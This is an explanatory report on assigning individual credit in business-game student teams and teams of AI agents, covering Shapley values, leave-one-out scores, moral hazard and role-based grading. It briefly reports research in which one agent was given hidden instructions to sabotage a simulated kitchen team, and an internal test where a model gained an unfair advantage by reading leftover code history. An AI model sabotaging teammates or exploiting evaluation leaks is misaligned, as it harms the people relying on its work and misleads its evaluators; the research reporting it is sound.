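# Measuring individual contributions in business-game teams and in teams of AI agents

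## Business games, teams of AI agents and the problem of a shared score

A business game is a simulation in which players, usually in teams, make decisions for a company or project over several rounds and receive a score for the results. Computer versions grew out of military war games in the late 1950s. Business schools now use them to teach general management, finance and marketing, and courses for working managers use them too.

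In most business games, several teams each run a company in the same simulated market. The members of a team divide up the jobs of an executive board, so that one runs marketing, another production, another finance, and often one acts as chief executive. In each round, which usually stands for a quarter of a year, the team reads its latest reports and decides matters such as prices, output and borrowing. The simulator, a program that models the market, processes all the teams' decisions together because one company's price cut takes sales from the others. It then sends each team its new results, and the next round begins. After the last round, the program ranks the companies.

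Many decisions can go into that ranking. Anderson and Lawton (1995), in *The Problem of Determining an "Individualized" Simulation's Validity as an Assessment Tool*, used a game with about 60 decisions a round for twelve rounds, or about 720 in total. The game calculated each team's final position from seven company figures, such as net income and stock price, none of which measures an individual's contribution. Imperial College London's *Business Simulation* describes a master's course in which students work in teams of five or six for eight rounds, each with a main area of responsibility. The ranking counts for 15% of the mark and a written strategic plan for the other 85%. Every member of a team gets the same mark because the work is considered a team effort.

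### How a team of AI agents is built

Developers of AI systems have recently run into the same difficulty. An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) together with its instructions, tools, memory and role, acting over many steps. Changing any of these changes the agent. The AI company Anthropic similarly says in its testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the software around it together.

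Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a programming tool, describes a typical team as having a lead agent, some teammates, a shared task list and a mailbox for messages. The user describes the job in ordinary language. The lead starts the teammates and adds tasks to the list, and teammates that are free claim them. A task that depends on another stays locked until that one is finished. The agents can message each other, and at the end the lead combines their findings into one answer. A role, such as security reviewer, is a reusable definition that can set an agent's tools, model and instructions, so two teammates may well run on different models.

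The lead is an orchestrating agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) breaks the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start another agent, which agent to give a task, how the agents communicate, how to combine their work, and when to stop. Some of these teams are far larger than any student board. Zhang cites the Chinese company Moonshot's figures of up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 system, and an Anthropic project in which sixteen agents built a C compiler.

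A team of AI agents, whatever its size, usually produces one product that receives one score. In an experiment in *COSAC* (2026), a paper on training such teams, agents work in sequence, from planning to finalization, to produce a computer program. Automatic tests score only the final program, so a planner that writes a bad plan gets the same score as a later agent that rightly ignores it.

### The tied outcome

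Suppose a company in a business game finishes second out of six, and the teacher converts this rank into a grade of 80. The chief executive, the marketing director and the production director met before every round to work out the decisions. The finance director came to the meetings and agreed with everything, but did nothing else. All four students get 80. They would also have got 80 if the marketing director had been the idle one and the company had still come second.

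In a tied outcome, all members of a team receive the same result, so the result alone is not enough to rank them. A finer grading scale or more rounds with the same team would not help, because the members would still share every result.

In *Students' Perceptions on the Individual Managerial Performance*, Bernard (2007) describes business games played by teams of four at a Brazilian university. One student in the chief executive's role reported making basically all the decisions alone because the teammates were not interested. Bernard had tried to prevent this by grading each role on its own figures, such as market share for marketing, but the idle teammates still received individual grades based on the chief executive's decisions.

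AI agents can also stop contributing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems in turns. One plans and checks, and the other carries out the reasoning. Training rewarded both according to the final answer. After training, the second agent often returned a blank or copied what the planner had written. The pair's score on a standard set of problems was 75.0 before training and 74.4 after it, a drop most people would take for noise. To find out what had happened, the researchers blocked the model's access to one agent's message and measured how much its predictions for the next message changed. For the idle agent, the change had become small. The researchers partly blamed a detail of the training formula that favours runs with fewer turns, so the shared reward may not be the whole explanation.

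### Four questions that one score cannot answer

Breaking the tie requires deciding what the individual score should measure. It could measure contribution, which is how much a member added to this team's result on this task, or ability, which is how well the member would do across many teams or tasks. It could also measure responsibility for failure, which depends on which action caused a run to fail and who took it. For students, it could also measure learning, which is the knowledge or skills they gained during the game.

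Ability, contribution, responsibility for failure and learning are different things, as the imaginary company can show. Suppose the finance director is the best analyst in the class and led a different team to first place last term, but contributed almost nothing to this one. The production director kept costs down for seven rounds and did more than anyone to put the company in the lead, but was also responsible for losing first place, after typing an extra zero into the last production order and filling the warehouse with unsold stock. The marketing director did solid work but learned nothing, having known it all beforehand, while the finance director learned a good deal by watching. Who was "best" depends on which of these the teacher has in mind.

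There is some evidence that real measurements also disagree. After their team game, Anderson and Lawton had each student run the same kind of company alone against computer-controlled rivals. They found no significant relationship between a student's solo result and the result of that student's team. They suggest that capable teammates can hide a weak member and weak teammates can hold back a strong one. This is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. Most of the other measures, including teammates' ratings and the mark for a written case, did not agree with the solo result either, and Anderson and Lawton concede that they had no measure of learning known to be valid against which to check any of them.

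Researchers can test the gap between contribution and responsibility in teams of AI agents by damaging one agent on purpose. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimated how much of a final answer's content came from each agent, then planted errors in one agent's work at a time. The ranking of agents by content supplied mostly matched the ranking by harm caused, but in some cases errors from an agent that had supplied little content could still make the whole system fail. An agent that mainly approves or passes on other agents' work would fit that description.

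A team member can be busy and still lower the team's score. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, put four AI agents with set roles into a simulated kitchen and counted the soups they served in three minutes. In some runs, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. The worst losses came when this agent carried half-finished ingredients to out-of-the-way tables, which made the others walk further. Its teammates also took longer to notice this than the other kinds of misbehaviour in the study. Judged by a count of its actions, the agent would have looked hard-working. All four agents ran on the same model, so the problem came entirely from the added instructions, and a score for the model's general ability would have missed it.

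### When the team's score is enough

Whether individual contributions are worth measuring depends on how the results will be used. A developer may want to know which model to put in which role, or which agent's instructions to rewrite after a failed run. Agent teams also use considerably more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) than a single agent does, so removing a member that adds nothing is an easy way to save money.

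Training is probably the most demanding use. Giving every agent the team's reward encourages an idle agent on a successful team to stay idle. In another experiment in *COSAC*, four small agents answered science questions one after another. Estimating a separate credit for each agent helped learning most clearly when the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the correct answer.

But many users don't need individual scores. Someone who orders a program from a team of agents wants the program to work, and will never employ the planner or the tester separately. Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced, not the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends checking the outcome of complex tasks for much the same reason. Both recommendations concern the steps an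 agent takes, not the members of a team, but the argument applies fairly well to teams too, because a member that looks superfluous in the log may be part of an unusual approach that works.

A developer can even choose a model for a role without splitting the credit, by running the team with one model as reviewer, running it again with another, and comparing the two team scores. But the number of possible teams grows quickly. With five roles and four candidate models there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible teams, and each would need several runs. Individual scores would let the developer fill one role at a time, provided that a good reviewer in one team is still a good reviewer in the next, which may well be false.

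The case for scoring only the team is therefore strongest for an AI team that will be used exactly as tested. It is weaker for students, because their team breaks up at the end of term and each member leaves with a personal grade that other people will take to describe that student.

### What AI agents allow that people do not

Students get tired, improve and remember earlier rounds, so a teacher cannot replay a round with the same people under the same conditions. Nor can a teacher make a copy of a team member. People also care about being judged and about judging their friends. Bernard made every team replace one member partway through the game. The chief executive dismissed someone in 11 of the 23 changes, and the stated reason was low individual performance in only one of those dismissals. Four of the dismissals were random, which Bernard thinks was probably a way to avoid an unfriendly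 act.

These objections don't apply to AI agents. A researcher can copy, reset or swap them and keep a trace, the full record of the team's messages and actions. Heo and colleagues started their normal and sabotaged runs from the same random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's chance events, so that they could compare each sabotaged run with a matching normal one. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) restart a run in the middle, replace a single message, let the agents continue to the end and see how the final score changes. This works only when the trace contains everything that the later agents read, which is true of only some teams.

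The control is also incomplete. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. Resetting can also fail. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its Claude model had gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left from earlier trials.

Copying brings a problem that is much milder in human teams. People tend to produce less per head as their group grows, a pattern known as the Ringelmann effect. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits the formula $R = N^{t-1}$ to groups of people and to AI agents that debate a question, where $N$ is the group's size and $R$ is the share of its potential output that it delivers. The exponent $t$ lies between 0.49 and 0.90 in three sets of human data and is at most 0.13 for the agents.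 By this formula, a group of eight people delivers between 35% and 81% of its potential, and a group of eight agents delivers at most 16%. The paper treats the likeness as structural only and does not conclude that the agents loaf as people do. It also finds far more redundancy among the agents, with correlations between pairs of 0.56 to 0.85, against 0.02 to 0.35 for people.

This kind of redundancy can distort the most obvious test of a member's worth, which is to remove the member and see how the result changes. Jiang and colleagues point out that when two agents supply the same vital information, the team can lose either one and still reconstruct the result. Removing them one at a time makes both look nearly worthless, even though the team would fail if it lost both.

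## What a team score can reveal about its members in theory

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) describes the same problem in ordinary workplaces, using the example of two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. The total weight they load in a day is easy to measure, but it does not show how much either man added. Economists call that amount a worker's marginal product, the change in output when that worker's input changes and everything else stays the same. Alchian and Demsetz argued that measuring it may cost so much that a firm will instead watch how hard people work and pay them for that. Effort is a risky substitute because a worker can be busy without helping, as the kitchen agent was when it carried ingredients to the wrong tables.

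A later article, *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, distinguishes cases where finding marginal products is difficult from cases where it is impossible because the members produce something together that they could not produce apart. Suppose two men load a crate that neither could lift alone. Without either man, the crate would not be loaded, so each man's marginal product is a whole crate. Watching them more closely would not change this. A firm that paid each man his marginal product would therefore pay for two crates for every one they loaded.

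### Measuring members and motivating them

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied teams in which nobody can see how hard each member works. He proved that if the members divide the whole output among themselves, no way of dividing it makes everyone work as hard as they should.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the steps of the proof. Each member $i$ chooses an effort $a_i$, which costs that member $c_i(a_i)$. The team's output $x$ depends on everyone's effort, and member $i$ receives a share $s_i(x)$. Effort is efficient when it makes output minus everyone's costs as large as possible, which requires

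$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i).$$

A member who cares about pay and effort will instead stop working harder at the point where

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i).$$

Both equations can hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, which means that each member gains the whole of every extra unit. But the shares add up to $x$, so their slopes add up to 1, and with two or more members they cannot all equal 1. This argument works only for smooth sharing rules, but Border's full proof also covers rules with jumps. An example with numbers shows the idea of that proof. Suppose the last hour of work by any of four partners costs that partner 60 and adds 60 to output. Nobody knows who skipped an hour, so to stop each partner from skipping it, everyone's pay must fall by 60 when output falls by 60. Total pay would then fall by 240, but a balanced budget allows it to fall by only 60.

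Students who share a grade are in much the same position. A student who gives up an evening to work raises the grades of all four team members, but may consider only their own grade when deciding whether to do it.

A team can make full effort an equilibrium if it doesn't always divide all of its output among its members. Suppose efficient effort costs each of four partners 200 and together they produce 1,000. Each gets 240 if output reaches 1,000, and nothing otherwise. A partner who slacks off loses 240 to save at most 200, so everyone working is an equilibrium. However, 40 is left over even when output reaches 1,000, and when it falls short, somebody outside the team has to take all of it. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that such contracts do not generally work when members dislike risk, and studied a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member when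 the outcome is low.

These contracts can motivate people to work without revealing who did what, so an innocent partner loses the 240 along with the guilty one. Alchian and Demsetz's cargo problem is about measurement, and it would remain even if both men always did their best. Measurement is the larger part of the problem for AI agents, because a language model has no free time to give up when it works. A developer can also give every agent the full team reward during training, since the rewards are only numbers and don't have to fit a budget. Holmstrom's theorem therefore does not by itself predict idle agents, although training can produce them in other ways.

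Holmstrom also showed that comparing workers with each other is useful only for the information it provides, and that competition has no value in itself. Business games already use comparison this way when they rank companies in the same simulated market. The ranking removes some of the luck the companies share, such as a recession that affects all of them, which gives a better measure of each team.

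### When team scores identify individuals

Suppose a teacher has many team scores but no other data. Whether the teacher can tell the members' contributions apart depends on who worked with whom and on what the teacher is willing to assume.

The simplest assumption is the additive model, in which a team's result is the sum of separate amounts, one for each member. Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, a study of how to infer individual contributions from team output, writes it as

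$$Y_j = \lambda_n(\alpha_{i_1} + \dots + \alpha_{i_n}) + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $Y_j$ is the output of team $j$, $\alpha_i$ is the amount for member $i$, $\lambda_n$ adjusts for a team of $n$ people, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything else, including luck. The examples below leave out $\lambda_n$, and leave out luck until the arithmetic is clear.

If A and B always work together, their team scores can be used to estimate only the sum of their contributions. If the pair scores 10 every time, A and B could be contributing 6 and 4, or 1 and 9. Changing their other teammates would not help if A and B still always worked together.

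Now let C replace B. If A and B scored 10, and A and C score 8, B is worth 2 more than C. Sports statisticians use this idea in "plus-minus" ratings, which Bonhomme's method generalises. But a swap identifies only the difference between the two people swapped, not the level of either. One more team solves the problem here. If B and C score 6, there are three equations:

$$A + B = 10, \qquad A + C = 8, \qquad B + C = 6.$$

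Each member appears in two equations, so adding all three equations gives $2(A+B+C) = 24$, and the three members together are worth 12. Subtracting each pair's score from 12 gives the value of the member left out, so C = 2, B = 4 and A = 6. This breaks the tie without requiring anyone to work alone.

Team membership can be written as a table with a row for each team and a column for each person, with 1 where the person was in the team and 0 elsewhere. In general, the scores determine every member's amount if the table has full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. Bonhomme gives an example with five workers. Workers 3 and 5 each produce something alone, which gives their amounts directly. A joint project by 3 and 4 then gives worker 4's amount, a project by 2, 4 and 5 gives worker 2's, and a project by 1 and 2 gives worker 1's, even though worker 1 never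 worked alone or with anyone who did.

This method can fail when roles are fixed, however many teams there are. Suppose every team has one planner and one coder, and nobody changes jobs. If we add 3 to every planner's amount and subtract 3 from every coder's, every team's score stays the same. We can therefore use the scores to rank planners against planners and coders against coders, but not to tell whether the planner or the coder contributed more. The same is true of a course in which students move between companies but a marketing director always stays a marketing director. Letting people change jobs would help only if each person contributed the same amount in both jobs, which is unlikely when, for example, a finance director takes over the factory. Bonhomme's model avoids this problem by assuming that a member's position in the team makes no difference. That assumption is reasonable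 for co-authors of an article but much less so for a company board.

Luck adds further uncertainty. In the example, A's lead over B is the score of AC minus the score of BC, or 2 points. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points, the difference has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8 points, which is more than the lead itself. Each pair would have to play eight rounds to bring that down to 1 point. Estimates for individuals in Bonhomme's data on economists and inventors are often very noisy too, because many of them produced only a few works.

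Luck also has to be unrelated to who joins which team. If good students hear that a company is about to have an excellent quarter and move there, the method will attribute that quarter's results to them. Random assignment prevents this, which is one reason Weidmann and Deming (2020), in *Team Players*, assigned people to several teams at random.

Finally, each member must contribute the same amount to every team. In the report's terms, the model assumes that a member's contribution to any team is simply that member's ability. If a student contributes a lot to one company and nothing to the next, there is no single amount for the equations to find.

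### What happens when members affect each other

The scores 10, 8 and 6 are also consistent with different individual values. Suppose A = 5, B = 3 and C = 3, with a bonus of 2 whenever A and B work together. Then A and B score 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, A and C score 8, and B and C score 6. B and C are equally good here, although B was twice as good as C in the additive version.

Infinitely many such versions exist, because for any bonus $b$ that A and B earn together, the amounts $A = 6 - b/2$, $B = 4 - b/2$ and $C = 2 + b/2$ reproduce all three scores.

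| Bonus for A and B together | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 (additive model) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

C can be the worst member of the group or the best, and even exact scores, free of luck, would not show which. A stays 2 points ahead of B in every row only because the table allows no bonus between A and C or between B and C. So rotating members breaks the tie only under an assumption about how they interact. The additive model, for example, assumes that they don't, and the result depends on that assumption as much as on the scores.

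Scoring more kinds of team would help. For all three members together, the additive model predicts a score of 12, and the version with a bonus of 2 predicts 13. But if the trio scored 13, the extra point might come from something that happens only when all three are present. Three people can form seven teams, counting each person alone as a team, and there are seven unknowns: three individual amounts, three bonuses for pairs and one for the trio. A researcher who scored all seven teams could solve for every unknown but would have no scores left to check the answer. The individual amounts would then be solo scores, which had no clear link to team results in Anderson and Lawton's study.

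Bonhomme found evidence of these bonuses after fitting the additive model, and then a model that allows for interaction, to data on economists' publications and inventors' patents. In both datasets, strong partners appeared to complement each other, producing more together than the additive model allows. Teams of AI agents may well show the opposite pattern, because redundancy between agents amounts to a negative bonus.

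### Removing one member: the leave-one-out score

Once members interact, "how much did A add?" has several reasonable answers, depending on who else is supposed to be there. Write $v(S)$ for the score of a team made up of the members in $S$, and $N$ for the full team. The leave-one-out score of member $i$ is the full team's result minus its result without that member:

$$L_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

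Take a software team with a planner, P, and two interchangeable coders, C and D. The planner alone produces nothing that works and scores 0. A coder alone scores 40, and so do the two coders together, because they write the same program. The planner with either coder scores 80, and all three together also score 80.

Without the planner, P, the team's score drops from 80 to 40, so P's leave-one-out score is 40. Removing only C or only D leaves the team's score at 80, so each coder gets 0. The three leave-one-out scores add up to 40, half of the team's score.

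Leave-one-out scores can also add up to more than the team's score. Without D, the remaining pair, P and C, still scores 80. P's leave-one-out score is still 40, but C's is now 80 because P alone scores 0. The two scores total 120 for a team that scored 80, the same problem as in the heavy crate example.

### Averaging over every order: the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, starts from an empty room. The members come in one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the score on arrival. Since the credit depends on who is already there, the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. As a formula,

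$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to the members in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those members arrive before $i$. For the software team there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | P adds | C adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, D | 0 | 80 | 0 |
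| P, D, C | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| C, P, D | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| C, D, P | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| D, P, C | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| D, C, P | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

So the Shapley value splits the 80 points equally, while the leave-one-out scores were 40, 0 and 0.

The orders of arrival are used only for averaging and are unrelated to the order in which the agents take their turns.

Shapley derived the formula from four conditions, or axioms, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists as follows:

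- Efficiency: the members' values add up to the full team's score.
- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every possible team get the same value.
- Dummy player: a member who adds nothing to any team gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two separate scores, each member's value is the sum of that member's values for the two.

Shapley proved that only one rule meets all four. When the additive model is true, the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value both equal the member's own amount, so the choice between them matters only when members interact. In the earlier example with a bonus of 2 for A and B, all three members together score 13. The leave-one-out scores are 7, 5 and 3, because A and B are each credited with the whole bonus. The Shapley values are 6, 4 and 3, because A and B split the bonus equally.

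### Which number to use

A developer who wants to save money by cutting one agent from the software team needs the leave-one-out score, which shows that removing C would not lower the team's score. If the developer took C's Shapley value of 26.7 as the expected loss, they would keep an agent that the team can do without.

The leave-one-out score is valid for only one dismissal at a time. If a developer dismissed both coders because each scored 0, only the planner would remain and the team would score 0. The scores have to be recalculated after the first dismissal, because C's score rises from 0 to 80 once the other coder is gone.

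The Shapley value suits someone who has to divide a fixed amount, such as a bonus or a training reward, and wants each member's share to depend on what that member adds. It describes a member of one particular team, and it can change a good deal when the rest of the team changes. With one coder, the planner gets 20 and the coder 60. With two coders, all three members get 26.7, and with three coders, the planner gets 30 and each coder 16.7. The team scores 80 every time, and the planner and the original coder do exactly the same work, but adding spare coders raises the planner's value from a third of the original coder's to nearly twice it. This is defensible as a measure of contribution to a given team, since a coder with two stand-ins is easier to replace, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of ability.

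Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using Shapley values to train teams of AI agents, partly on the grounds that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no credit. This holds if D can only repeat what C has written, because D then adds nothing to any team. But if D writes the program independently, D gets 26.7, even though the work is just as redundant. Jiang and colleagues give a case of pure duplication, in which three agents each supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 14/3. Independent duplicates share the credit for the work, so a developer who wants to discourage duplication needs some other penalty.

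Yang and colleagues use the Shapley value only for successful runs. When a run fails and scores 0, the values must add up to 0, so there is no credit to distribute. For failed runs, they propose finding the first error, which is closer to measuring responsibility than contribution.

### The case against the Shapley value

The most practical objection is that the calculation requires scores for teams that may never exist, such as a planner without a coder or a business-game company with only a finance director. Three members can form seven possible teams and ten can form 1,023, but a teacher normally sees only one of them.

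When the members are AI agents, researchers can run the missing teams, although this takes more computing and the scores are noisy. They must also decide what an agent's absence means. Yang and colleagues replace each absent agent with a fixed baseline, which may do nothing or may be a standard model. They replay the original run up to the absent agent's first turn and let the remaining agents continue from there. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The choice of baseline can change the results considerably. Suppose an ordinary model takes the planner's place whenever P is absent, and the coders, alone or together, then score 60 instead of 40, while the other scores stay the same. P's Shapley value falls from 26.7 to 13.3, and each coder's rises to 33.3, even though P is the same agent. P's value now measures how much better P is than the substitute, which is often what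 a developer wants to know.

Jiang and colleagues raise the further difficulty that the same agents can produce different results if they speak in a different order or if their messages take a different route. The formula allows only one score for each set of members. One can fix the order and the routes and calculate values that hold for that arrangement, but Jiang and colleagues instead estimate a version of the Shapley value from the record of a single run.

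The axioms behind the Shapley value are a choice, and additivity is the easiest to attack. Serrano considers it the axiom with the least normative content, more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. But the Shapley value can be derived without it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the dummy player axiom with the single condition that a member's allocation must not fall if their added value to every possible team rises or stays the same. Only the Shapley value satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry.

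Young's version makes it easier to see which conditions other rules fail. A shared grade, treated as an equal division of the team's result, meets efficiency and symmetry but fails Young's condition, because a student who improves while three teammates get worse can end up with a lower grade. Leave-one-out scores meet symmetry and Young's condition but do not add up to the team's result. Someone who only wants to know whom to dismiss does not need them to add up, and so has no particular reason to prefer the Shapley value.

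A teacher may also deliberately reject the dummy player axiom, under which a member who adds nothing gets nothing. *Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) shows that replacing this one axiom leads from the Shapley value to equal division. Under the replacement, a member gets nothing if every team containing that member is worthless. Equal division is the only solution that satisfies this rule together with efficiency, symmetry and additivity. Imperial gives every student in a company the same mark because the work is a team effort, which fits the case for equal division. The finance director who agreed with everything would get nothing under Shapley's axioms and an equal share under van den Brink's, and no measurement can settle which is fair.

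The core, another well-known concept in game theory, is the set of ways to divide a team's result that no group of members could improve on by leaving and working for themselves. The software team has no such division. Each coder could earn 40 alone, so each must receive at least 40, which uses up all 80 points and leaves P with nothing. P and either coder would then do better by leaving together. The core is useful for predicting how partners with other options will bargain. It is less useful here because students in a course and agents in a program usually cannot leave and take the company with them.

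### When an equal split is the right answer

The software team's three Shapley values are equal, so they give the same shares as a shared grade, which is equal whatever the members do. But the Shapley values depend on how these particular members affect the score, and with one coder fewer they would have been 20 and 60.

Members who look very unequal can also have equal Shapley values. Serrano describes a parliament with 100 seats, where a majority needs 51. Two parties have 46 seats each, a third has 5, and three more have 1 each. Any two of the three largest parties can pass a law, and the three smallest never make a difference. The Shapley value gives a third of the power to each of the three largest, so the party with 5 seats gets as much as a party with 46. Judging these three parties by their size, or agents in a similar position by the length of their messages, would wrongly rank some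 above others.

Jiang and colleagues' three agents are identical, so any ranking of them would be a mistake. A method that always picks a winner would still pick one, probably because of noise. Teachers and developers looking for the best member of a team should therefore be prepared for the possibility that no member is best.

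## What records from business-game courses show

A teacher who must grade every student but has only one ranking per company cannot calculate Shapley values, because they require results for teams that never played. Most teachers have instead combined the company's result with other evidence. For *Methods for Evaluating Performance on Business Simulations* (1990), Anderson and Lawton sent questionnaires to 374 likely users of business games and received 146 usable replies. The average team had 3.8 students, and 88% of respondents used two to six grading methods. Besides the company's result, teachers have used tests on the rules of the game, essays about the company's performance and ratings by teammates.

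A journal article on the survey followed in 1992, and later papers disagree about the survey's main finding. Anderson and Lawton (1997), in *Performance on a TE Simulation*, say that every respondent counted financial performance towards the grade. (A TE, or "total enterprise", simulation covers all the main departments of a company.) Washbush and Gosenpud (1994), in *Simulation Performance and Learning Revisited*, put the figure at 93% of 146 users, and Dickinson (2003), in *The Feasibility of the Balanced Scorecard for Business Games*, puts it at 92.5%, which would be 135 people. By any of these figures, nearly all the teachers graded individuals partly on a result the whole team shared.

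Anderson and Lawton (1990), in *The Relationship Between Financial Performance and Other Measures of Learning*, report that the company's result counted for between 20% and 100% of the game grade, with a median of 30%. The game made up about 30% of the course grade on average, so in a typical course the company's result probably decided about a tenth of a student's final grade.

It is less clear what that tenth measured. In the same paper, Anderson and Lawton compared the financial results of ten student companies with their members' scores on quizzes, assignments and exams about the game. The results were not related to the team's average score, the leader's score or the best member's score. Only the team's written annual plan showed a link. But with ten companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could have detected only very strong links.

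Washbush and Gosenpud tested students before and after the game to see how much they had learned. In one class, students in the lower-ranked companies improved by 17.7 percentage points and those in the higher-ranked companies by 11.5. In a second class, the improvements were 15.3 and 12.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results don't support the idea that the winners learn most.

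### Scores for each job

One remedy is to give each job in the company its own figures. Teach (1997), in *The Design of an Internet Game*, describes a game called Compromise, in which four players run a company by sending each other electronic messages. Each job has two role indicators:

- Manufacturing: the value of the inventory as a percentage of sales, and the direct cost of making each unit.
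- Marketing: market share and gross margin.
- Comptroller (the finance job): the share of the other departments' budgets left unspent, and the income from investing spare cash.
- Executive: profit as a percentage of assets, and profit as a percentage of sales.

The program plots each player's two figures on a graph next to those of players with the same job in rival companies. Marketing directors therefore compete with other marketing directors, and nobody has to decide whether marketing matters more than manufacturing.

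Bernard (2004), in *Assessing Individual Performance in a Total Enterprise Simulation*, developed this idea into a grading method that other teachers could use with other games. It has six steps:

1. Assign every student to a job and a team. Bernard prefers to let students choose their job and to assign the teams at random.
2. Choose three or four indicators for each job from the reports that the game already produces.
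3. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights for each job add up to 100%.
4. Score each student against the students who do the same job in other companies.
5. Show students their scores after each round, along with their running totals.
6. Move students to other jobs or teams where necessary. They keep the points they have earned.

Bernard suggests these indicators:

| Job | Higher is better | Lower is better | Nearer zero is better |
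|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Market share, sales growth, sales | | Demand-to-sales ratio |
| Production | Productivity, employee motivation | Unit cost | Production programming |
| Finance | Current liquidity ratio | Cash flow balance, abnormal interest paid, debt-to-asset ratio | |
| Personnel | Employee productivity, motivation | Employee turnover | Employees needed against employees present |
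| Chief executive | Share value, return on equity, net profit margin, cumulative dividends | | |

The chief executive's indicators are simply the company's results, so the method does nothing to separate that student from the team.

Bernard offers three scales for turning an indicator into points. The first gives 10 to the best company and 1 to the worst, and spaces the others evenly between them. The second gives the worst company 1 point, the next worst 2, and so on. The third divides each company's figure by the best company's figure. For five companies with different market shares, the scales give these points:

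| Market share | Scale from 1 to 10 | Scale by rank | Share of the best figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 24% | 7.75 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 22% | 5.50 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 17% | 3.25 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 11% | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

Another of Bernard's examples uses the scale by rank to work out a marketing director's whole score. The director's company came second of five in market share (4 points), fourth in sales growth (2), third in sales (3) and first in its demand-to-sales ratio (5). The director's score for the quarter is 4 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 14 out of a possible 20. With 13 points from the previous quarter, the director has a total of 27, the third highest among the five marketing directors.

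Ranks don't show how far apart companies are. Dickinson points out that students may reasonably ask why a close second place earns as much as a distant one. In the table, the companies with 24% and 22% have the same difference in rank as those with 17% and 11%, although the first gap is 2 percentage points and the second is 6. Bernard recognised this problem and later switched to the third scale.

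But dividing by the best figure can exaggerate small differences between figures near zero. In the 2007 paper, Bernard applied this method to a similar marketing director, with a maximum of 2.5 points per indicator. A market share of 22% against a best of 28% earned 1.96 points, while sales growth of 1% against a best of 3% earned only 0.83. The growth figures are closer together than the market shares, but the ratio between them is larger because they are closer to zero. A single unusual quarter can also change the growth figure most.

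### How the method worked in class

Bernard first tried the method on 63 undergraduates in Brazil, in teams of four. They played nine quarters, and the role scores counted only in the last five. The role scores made up 25% of the course grade, and company results another 25%.

In a questionnaire after the course, 84% of students considered their individual score a good indicator for grading what they had learned. The students rated its importance at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the company's share value and 3.5 for its return on equity. Bernard also noticed that absences fell to almost none once the individual scores began. Better attendance is a benefit, but the penalty for absence alone might have caused it, because students who missed a round received the lowest score on every indicator.

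The pilot collected opinions but did not check the scores against any other measure of what each student had done. Opinions were more mixed in the 2007 follow-up, where only 43% of 74 students thought the individual grade matched what they had learned, and 51% thought it was too low. Still, among students who had played an earlier game without individual scores, 72% enjoyed the version with them more. Students can like a grade because it looks fair or gives them some control over their own mark, even if it does not measure contribution accurately.

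### Why a role score is not an individual score

In Teach's game, market share depends on more than the marketing director's decisions. Demand for a product depends on its price, advertising, number of sales representatives and quality. The marketing director decides the first three, but manufacturing determines quality through its spending on quality control, and the comptroller sets each department's budget. Teach wanted this interdependence so that no job alone would be responsible for success or failure. This is a sensible way to make students cooperate, but it means each job's ratings partly measure the other players.

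A mistake by one team member can lower another's score. Suppose a marketing director creates demand for 12,000 units and the factory makes only 9,000. The company loses a quarter of its possible sales, which lowers three of the director's four indicators in Bernard's table: sales, sales growth and market share. The unmet demand also worsens the fourth. Bernard recommends using several indicators over several rounds to reduce the effect of luck, but one factory decision would worsen all four of these together. The table also counts employee motivation for both the production director and the personnel director, so both get credit if either of them improves it.

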